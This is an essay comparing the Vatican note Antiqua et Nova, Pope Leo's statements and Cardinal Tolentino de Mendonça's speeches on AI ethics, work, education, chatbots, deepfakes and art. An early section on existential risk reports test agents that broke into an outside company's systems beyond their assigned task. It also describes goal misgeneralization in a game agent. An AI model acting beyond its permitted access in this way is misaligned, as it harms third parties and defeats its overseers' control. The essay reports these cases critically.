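After discussing weapons, *Antiqua et Nova* turns to the "existential risk" that some AI researchers see, a threat to whole regions or to humanity itself. It says this danger "demands serious attention" (paragraph 101), but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is how people with malicious intentions might misuse AI (paragraph 102).

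The researchers most worried about existential risk usually fear that people will build very capable systems whose goals differ from what anyone intended, and then be unable to correct them or switch them off. This danger doesn't require a malicious person or an overly destructive weapon. Paragraph 45 seems to dismiss it, since it says that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", even when people can't reconstruct how the systems work.

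That is not quite how developers train modern systems. They reward behaviour that scores well, and the system learns whatever produces the score, which may differ from the goal they intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned a different goal from the one they assigned, but nobody could have told the two apart during training.

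In paragraph 45, however, the dicasteries also concede that as AI becomes better at learning independently, people's ability to control it "may effectively diminish". They say a critical question is how to make sure that AI works for people and not against them. Safety researchers ask nearly the same question. The dicasteries don't answer it before returning to human responsibility in the next paragraph.

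A case from July 2026 shows why the ranking in paragraph 102 has become harder to defend. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. In one sense they were pursuing their assigned goal of doing well in the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company, and no malicious person was involved. The incident was neither human misuse nor a threat to humanity's survival, so it has no obvious place in the dicasteries' two categories.

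The note's account of responsibility holds up better. The agents' behaviour does not excuse OpenAI, which built them and set them the test. But a developer could be entirely responsible for a system that it could no longer control. The dicasteries explain responsibility in detail but only warn about control.

"More immediate" refers to timing, not to which danger is greater, and the claim was reasonable in January 2025. By late 2026, though, loss of control was no longer a purely theoretical risk, at least on a small scale.

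### What Leo means by disarming AI

The dicasteries had asked for more human control over autonomous weapons. Pope Leo's encyclical is more urgent about this. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes his warning about "increasingly autonomous weapons systems practically beyond human reach to govern effectively".

Leo also calls for "disarming" AI, by which he means more than removing it from weapons. According to Fox News' *Pope warns AI must be ‘disarmed’ to protect humanity*, he warned that without moral limits AI could become a force for "domination, exclusion and death". His examples include biased data that keeps people from getting health care or a job. He compared the governance of AI with nuclear arms control and wrote that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. Disarming AI is therefore compatible with using it. Leo thinks disarming it is not enough by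 itself, and that governments and institutions also have to build systems that rest on trust and human dignity.

The nuclear comparison is more useful for setting the aim of disarmament than for working out the method. Inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, but anyone who has a model's files can copy them, so a treaty on military AI would be much harder to verify. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, an article for the Arms Control Association, emphasises that Leo does not want to leave the main decisions to the technology elite and appeals to citizens, AI builders, governments and international organisations. His appeal applies the note's principle of subsidiarity to disarmament.

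### Do the rules need Catholic premises?

The legislators behind the European Union's AI Act reached several of the same rules without appealing to theology. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions take effect in stages.

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025. The Act's *Recital 31* warns that scoring may exclude certain groups and violate the right to dignity, reasons that the dicasteries would recognise. The ban covers scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that such bans must be applied case by case. Lawful credit scoring, insurance pricing and fraud detection fall outside the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The note mostly urges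 caution where the Act prohibits, but its warning extends to social and economic decisions generally, including a bank's decision about a loan.

The two agree closely on human oversight, but the EU's rules do not apply yet. The AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. That would give the surgeon much of what she needs. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed these duties because the technical standards were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly,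 although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. According to the European Commission, identifying people who need preventive care does not count as deciding eligibility, provided that nobody uses the system's output to prioritise or exclude them. The Act's coverage therefore depends on who uses a system and for what, whereas the dicasteries' rule that a person must decide on treatment has no such limits.

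The note and the Act differ most over war. The Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military or national security purposes, although SAIG points out in a guide to the bans that systems with both civilian and military uses are not exempt. The note's strongest demand, to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, therefore has no counterpart in the Act. The exemption reflects the limits of EU powers over defence more than any view about machines that kill, so this difference is not evidence that the demand needs Catholic premises.

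The Catholic premises matter more for how permanent the rules are. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context. If AI became reliably better than surgeons at ranking patients, European legislators could decide that less oversight was enough, but the dicasteries could not. They want a person in charge because they believe only a person is a moral agent, however well AI performs.

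Other believers share much of this without accepting the pope's authority. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution called *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* in June 2023, nineteen months before the note. It also starts from the creation of human beings in God's image, and it calls for human dignity to be central to any regulation of AI. The resolution is short and general, without the note's detailed treatment of hospitals or weapons, but it shows that the theological starting point is not specifically Catholic.

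The Rome Call, the voluntary pledge of 2020, has even broader support. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it at the Vatican in January 2023, and leaders of other religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, joined in Hiroshima in July 2024. Many Buddhists do not believe in a creator, so people can support the pledge's principles without accepting the note's doctrine that humans are made in the image of God. However, it is easier to agree on general principles. The pledge's six principles include responsibility and transparency, but none of them prohibits autonomous weapons.

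## Work, education, relationships and culture: the note and the cardinal's own speeches

Tolentino de Mendonça signed the whole note, including its call to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons. His own speeches and essays on AI cover fewer subjects, mostly education and culture, which are his dicastery's two areas. His main texts of 2026 are *Catholic Universities as a Source of Inspiration*, a lecture he gave in Zagreb in May to the European Federation of Catholic Universities, and *L’empatia è una risorsa che le università cattoliche portano in sé* ("Empathy is a resource that Catholic universities carry within them"), an essay for an art exhibition, signed on 7 August. He discusses neither AGI nor military AI in them, and in Zagreb he mentioned the arms race only as something that takes money away from education. Press reports of his other speeches don't quote him on AGI or military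 AI either. His silence probably has more to do with his audiences, mostly universities and readers, than with any disagreement with the note.

### Work and a person's worth

Antiqua et Nova's criticism of AI at work starts with its effects on people who keep their jobs. Companies promise that AI will take over dull tasks, but paragraph 67 says that workers often have to adapt to the speed of the machine instead. They can lose skills, come under automated surveillance and end up with more repetitive work than before. For example, an insurance clerk who used to assess claims herself might now approve an AI system's assessments, one every 40 seconds, while software records her pauses. Her pay may be the same, but she would slowly lose the ability to judge claims, and therefore to notice the system's mistakes.

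Other people lose their jobs altogether. The dicasteries fear that replacing workers will enrich a few and impoverish many, and that human labour may eventually lose its economic value (paragraph 68). They also see work as a way for people to grow, form relationships and contribute to a common life (paragraph 69). They would therefore have reason to oppose a fully automated economy even if the government prevented poverty by taxing the companies that profit and paying everyone an income.

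Antiqua et Nova claims that human lives are valuable whatever they produce, which implies that a person who never works again loses none of their worth. This is compatible with valuing work, because something can be good for people without being the source of their worth, as friendship is. The harder problem is that the note doesn't separate work from employment. Someone who cares for a parent or runs a choir gets most of the benefits described in paragraph 69, apart from the wage. The argument therefore supports having useful things to do more strongly than it supports keeping any particular job.

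The dicasteries worry that AI will benefit only the large companies that control it, and not the businesses that use it (paragraph 64). They also value a variety of financial institutions, including locally rooted ones, and think that handing finance over entirely to digital technology would reduce that variety (paragraph 65). They ask the international community to give high priority to job security and just wages, but propose no specific measures.

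The cardinal has said little about work. In Zagreb he mentioned the insecurity of young people entering the workforce, and in his August essay he wrote that empathy makes a workplace a place of recognition as well as production. Job losses came up on 2 June 2026, when he received 46 leaders from Lasallian universities, which belong to a Catholic teaching tradition founded by John Baptist de La Salle. *Il cardinale Tolentino ai Lasalliani* (La Salle, 2026), an account by the universities' own association, attributes the warning that many jobs could become obsolete to the visitors and the Vatican representatives together, so it is weak evidence of his personal view. The group concluded that universities should help students anticipate these changes, not just react to them.

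### The teacher's presence

In the Vatican's note, education means forming a whole person, and the relationship between teacher and student is central to it. Teachers pass on knowledge, but they also show students the pleasure of finding something out, and students work harder for someone who cares about them. According to paragraph 79, a teacher's physical presence creates a relationship that AI cannot replicate. This reasoning would also apply to a person teaching by video, who is not physically present either.

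The dicasteries welcome AI in education if people use it prudently, within an existing relationship between teacher and student, and for the proper goals of education (paragraph 80). It can then widen access, adapt to individual students and give them immediate feedback. The dicasteries think this could help most where educational resources are scarce, but their conditions are hardest to meet there. A village school with no mathematics teacher, for example, could gain a great deal from an AI tutor even though it has no teacher-student relationship for the tutor to support. The dicasteries don't say whether the tutor alone would be better than nothing.

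In education, *Antiqua et Nova* mainly warns against tools that supply answers without prompting students to work anything out (paragraph 82). Footnote 152 quotes a UNESCO guide in which experts call some uses of generative AI "writing without thinking". A student who starts from an AI-generated outline has skipped working out how the ideas follow from one another, which is much of the reason for setting an essay. AI programs also invent facts that students may believe. Under paragraph 84, people should always be open about their use of AI and never misrepresent it.

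### What the cardinal tells universities

Tolentino de Mendonça urged Catholic universities to take part in AI's development eighteen months before the note. Catholic News Service's *Catholic universities must engage with AI's development, cardinal says* covers his address on 13 July 2023 to a Milan conference on the future of Catholic universities in the AI age. He told them to become "great laboratories of the future" and said that the next great investment in AI had to be in people, so that they could develop their creative and ethical abilities as well as their cognitive ones. Paragraph 83 of the note urged Catholic universities to be "great laboratories of hope". The similar wording suggests that he may have written the paragraph but doesn't prove it, since Vatican writers often use the image. Pope Leo, for example, has called Catholic education a "laboratory of discernment".

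He had sounded less confident in Lisbon that May. Agência Ecclesia (2023) quotes him as saying that humanity was in the eye of a storm and would have to find a balance "that we do not yet see clearly". The report also uses the phrase "dictatorship of algorithms", but in the reporter's summary rather than in a quotation. The cardinal was talking about a general technological revolution in which any part of reality can become numbers.

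By 2026 Tolentino de Mendonça had taken a firmer position on AI in teaching. In Zagreb, he called AI an auxiliary tool that can never replace the teacher or thought itself. The dicasteries had based their argument on the teacher's presence, but he appealed to the purpose of a university, which is to form people who can reflect ethically on the technologies they use. He also cited the Spanish philosopher María Zambrano, for whom a teacher is above all someone in whose presence students question themselves. An AI tutor can ask probing questions, but a student may not feel answerable to it as she might to a teacher she admires.

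He then distinguished convergent thinking, the search for correct answers, from divergent thinking, which includes creativity, analogy and intuition. Universities should use AI to strengthen both, he said, but "no machine can authentically replicate" the divergent kind. This is doubtful as a claim about results, because the dicasteries had already accepted that AI can propose solutions its programmers never expected, and some of those would look a lot like divergent thinking. If "authentically" means "as a human being does it", the claim is easier to defend but does little to help universities decide which tasks to keep for students. A better reason for his advice is that students who never practise making analogies will be bad at it, however good the machines are.

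The cardinal goes furthest beyond the note when he criticises Catholic universities. He told the Zagreb audience that the technocratic paradigm is a temptation within these universities whenever they treat students as users and teachers as service providers. He also warned against directing research too much towards patents and economic applications. Both problems can arise in a university that doesn't use AI.

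Slowness is another theme in the cardinal's speeches. In Zagreb he called for learning to become "slow and patient", and he told the Lasallian leaders that education was like planting a seed, which needs time. The note contains only hints of this theme, such as the complaint in paragraph 82 about training young people to generate quick responses.

### How schools could test the advice

Some of this advice rests on predictions that an experiment could test. An education ministry could divide 90 schools at random into three equal groups. In the first, teachers would use an AI tutor in lessons, in the second, pupils would use it on their own, and the third would carry on as before. If pupils learned most in the first group, that would support the condition in paragraph 80 that AI should work within an existing relationship between teacher and student. If pupils using the tutor on their own did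 just as well, the dicasteries would need a reason other than learning for that condition. A later exam without the tutor would show whether pupils had come to depend on it, which is the fear in paragraph 81.

The ministry would have to look beyond the average score, which would rise even if the tutor helped only the strongest pupils and widened the gap between pupils. In La Salle's account of the June meeting, the cardinal and his staff said the fundamental question about technology is how people use it and who benefits.

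Test scores also don't measure most of what the dicasteries mean by education. A pupil could pass every exam without having had the example of a good teacher, so an experiment like this would test the practical advice much more than the ideal behind it.

### Chatbots and empathy

People can no longer assume they will know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine. In paragraph 59 of the Vatican's note, the dicasteries partly blame this on practitioners who describe AI in human terms. They try to avoid the same mistake, and explain in footnote 7 that they use words such as "predict" only figuratively. In paragraph 60, they worry particularly about children, who may learn from chatbots to treat relationships as transactions and to see teachers as dispensers of information. They cite no evidence for this prediction about child development.

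Antiqua et Nova objects in more detail to simulated empathy. Paragraph 61 describes empathy as grasping what another person is living through while remembering that the experience is theirs. Empathy includes understanding someone's silences, and the body plays a central part in it. AI can produce the right phrases, but the dicasteries hold that it cannot experience empathy.

Antiqua et Nova holds that passing an AI system off as a person is always wrong, and that doing so for fraud is a grave ethical violation (paragraph 62). But many people who use companion chatbots know they are talking to a machine, so the objection in their case has to be the one in paragraph 63, that the chatbot replaces relationships with other people and with God. The dicasteries approve of AI that helps people connect with one another.

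Without her chatbot, a widow whom nobody visits would have silence rather than a friend. The dicasteries' call to console those in sorrow is a fair criticism of her neighbours, but it doesn't show that she should switch the chatbot off. There are other reasons for caution. At a Vatican conference on 21 May 2026, the New York Times journalist Kashmir Hill described people who had lost touch with reality through relationships with chatbots (de Carvalho, 2026, *Analyzing AI's impact on media, communities and inequalities*).

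The cardinal's August essay provides a better argument about AI companions than the note does, although he doesn't apply it to them directly. He explains that the German philosopher Theodor Lipps understood empathy as projection, in which I look at your face and read into it feelings I have had myself. Edith Stein, a philosopher in Edmund Husserl's circle and later a Catholic saint, saw a problem with this: if I find only my own feelings in your face, I never perceive yours. She held that I experience your grief as yours, but not in the way you experience it. The dicasteries cite her dissertation in footnote 122, but the cardinal makes it the centre of his account of empathy.

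Lipps's description seems to fit a man who feels that his chatbot understands him. If the chatbot has no inner life, which Stein's theory cannot settle, the man has supplied all the feeling himself and has reached nobody. Her theory also complicates Leo's remark, which the cardinal repeats, that an artificial system cannot suffer with those who suffer. On Stein's account, a human comforter doesn't feel the sufferer's own pain either. The difference must be that the comforter can recognise the pain as someone else's and care about it.

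### Deepfakes

AI can mislead people by accident, when a system produces false information that looks real, or on purpose, when somebody uses it to deceive them. The dicasteries find deliberate deception more troubling, especially deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio that do real harm to the people they depict (paragraph 87). Fakes also harm society more widely, because people who have seen enough of them start to doubt everything, and groups then settle on their own versions of the facts (paragraph 88). The dicasteries want careful regulation, and they ask everyone who shares AI-generated content to check that it is true.

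Tolentino de Mendonça spoke about deepfakes at the May conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces", which his dicastery helped to organise. When a deepfake shows someone saying words they never spoke, he said, "it is the very grammar of the human encounter that is altered" (National Catholic Register, *Vatican Warns That AI ‘Deepfakes’ Threaten the Human Experience*, 2026).

"Grammar" is a useful metaphor. If you see and hear your sister asking for money, you assume it's her without weighing the evidence, just as you understand a sentence without consulting a rule of grammar. Once anyone can fake her face and voice, your real sister has to prove who she is. Deepfakes therefore burden even honest people whom nobody has ever faked. The dicasteries make a similar point about public trust, while the cardinal's is about what happens between two people.

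His wording is slightly too broad, however. Suppose a woman loses her voice to illness and uses software that imitates it from old recordings. The software produces sentences she has never spoken, but she chose them, so listeners are right to think that she is speaking. A deepfake is wrong because its maker uses somebody's face or voice, without permission, to make that person appear to say things they didn't say. The cardinal could agree, since he told the conference that the aim was to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. De Carvalho also quotes him as saying that preserving something doesn't mean locking it "away in a display case".

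### Does a story need someone who lived it?

The cardinal adds most to the note when he speaks about art. Paragraph 4 lists art among the areas that AI affects, but the note has no section on it. In paragraph 3, the dicasteries accept that AI can produce text and images that nobody can tell from human work.

Tolentino de Mendonça prepared a speech on AI for Book 2.0, an event in Lisbon, on 16 September 2026, but he was too hoarse to speak, so the presenter read it out. Comunidade Cultura e Arte's *Tolentino alerta que inteligência artificial pode fazer esquecer o valor humano* (2026) quotes the text at length. He granted that AI can produce whole narratives faster than any human being ever will, but warned that people under pressure to be efficient could forget that a story has value "because someone lived it". He also said that a simulation is not testimony, even when people mistake it for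 testimony.

The argument works best for writing that is testimony. Readers believe a prison memoir because they think its author was there. If they learned that a machine had invented it, they would lose that reason, and good prose would not make up for the loss. The same would be true if a person had invented it. The memoir's credibility depends on whether the events happened to the person who claims to be telling them, which human authorship does not guarantee.

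Fiction is a harder case because writers describe things they haven't experienced, as Dante did in the lines the dicasteries quote on the joys of the highest heaven. The cardinal's broader claim, that every authentic story begins with one human being looking at another, allows for this. A novelist who invents a murderer has still known anger and watched other people. But language models learn from what millions of such people have written, so their stories also derive from human experience, at second hand. The cardinal needs to explain why an author's own experience matters to a reader who will never know anything about the author.

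One possible answer is that readers care about where things come from as well as what they are like. A letter from a dead parent and a perfect copy contain the same words, but most people would rather keep the original. This supports the cardinal's statement that AI texts are not "immediately comparable" to a story or a poem. On this view, machine writing is a different kind of thing from human writing, and worse for a reader who wants to hear from another person. But this doesn't show that its sentences are worse, or that a reader who wants an absorbing plot has any reason to avoid it.

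The cardinal also warned that algorithms make stories more alike. This claim is separate from the one about lived experience. Sameness would be a defect in the writing itself, and researchers could look for it by comparing large numbers of human and machine texts. Human authors who copy each other could have the same defect.

The cardinal told the Lisbon audience that culture cannot live on yesterday's myths and epics, and that writers should map the present even when it seems unheroic. His argument does not rule out AI as a writer's tool, although in Zagreb he quoted the poet Paul Celan's line that "only real hands write true poems". For example, a refugee with little schooling might tell her story to an AI system and ask it to write the book. The book would pass the cardinal's main test because she lived the story, but many of the sentences would not be hers. If she followed the dicasteries'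 rule of openness for schools, her readers would at least know how the book was made.
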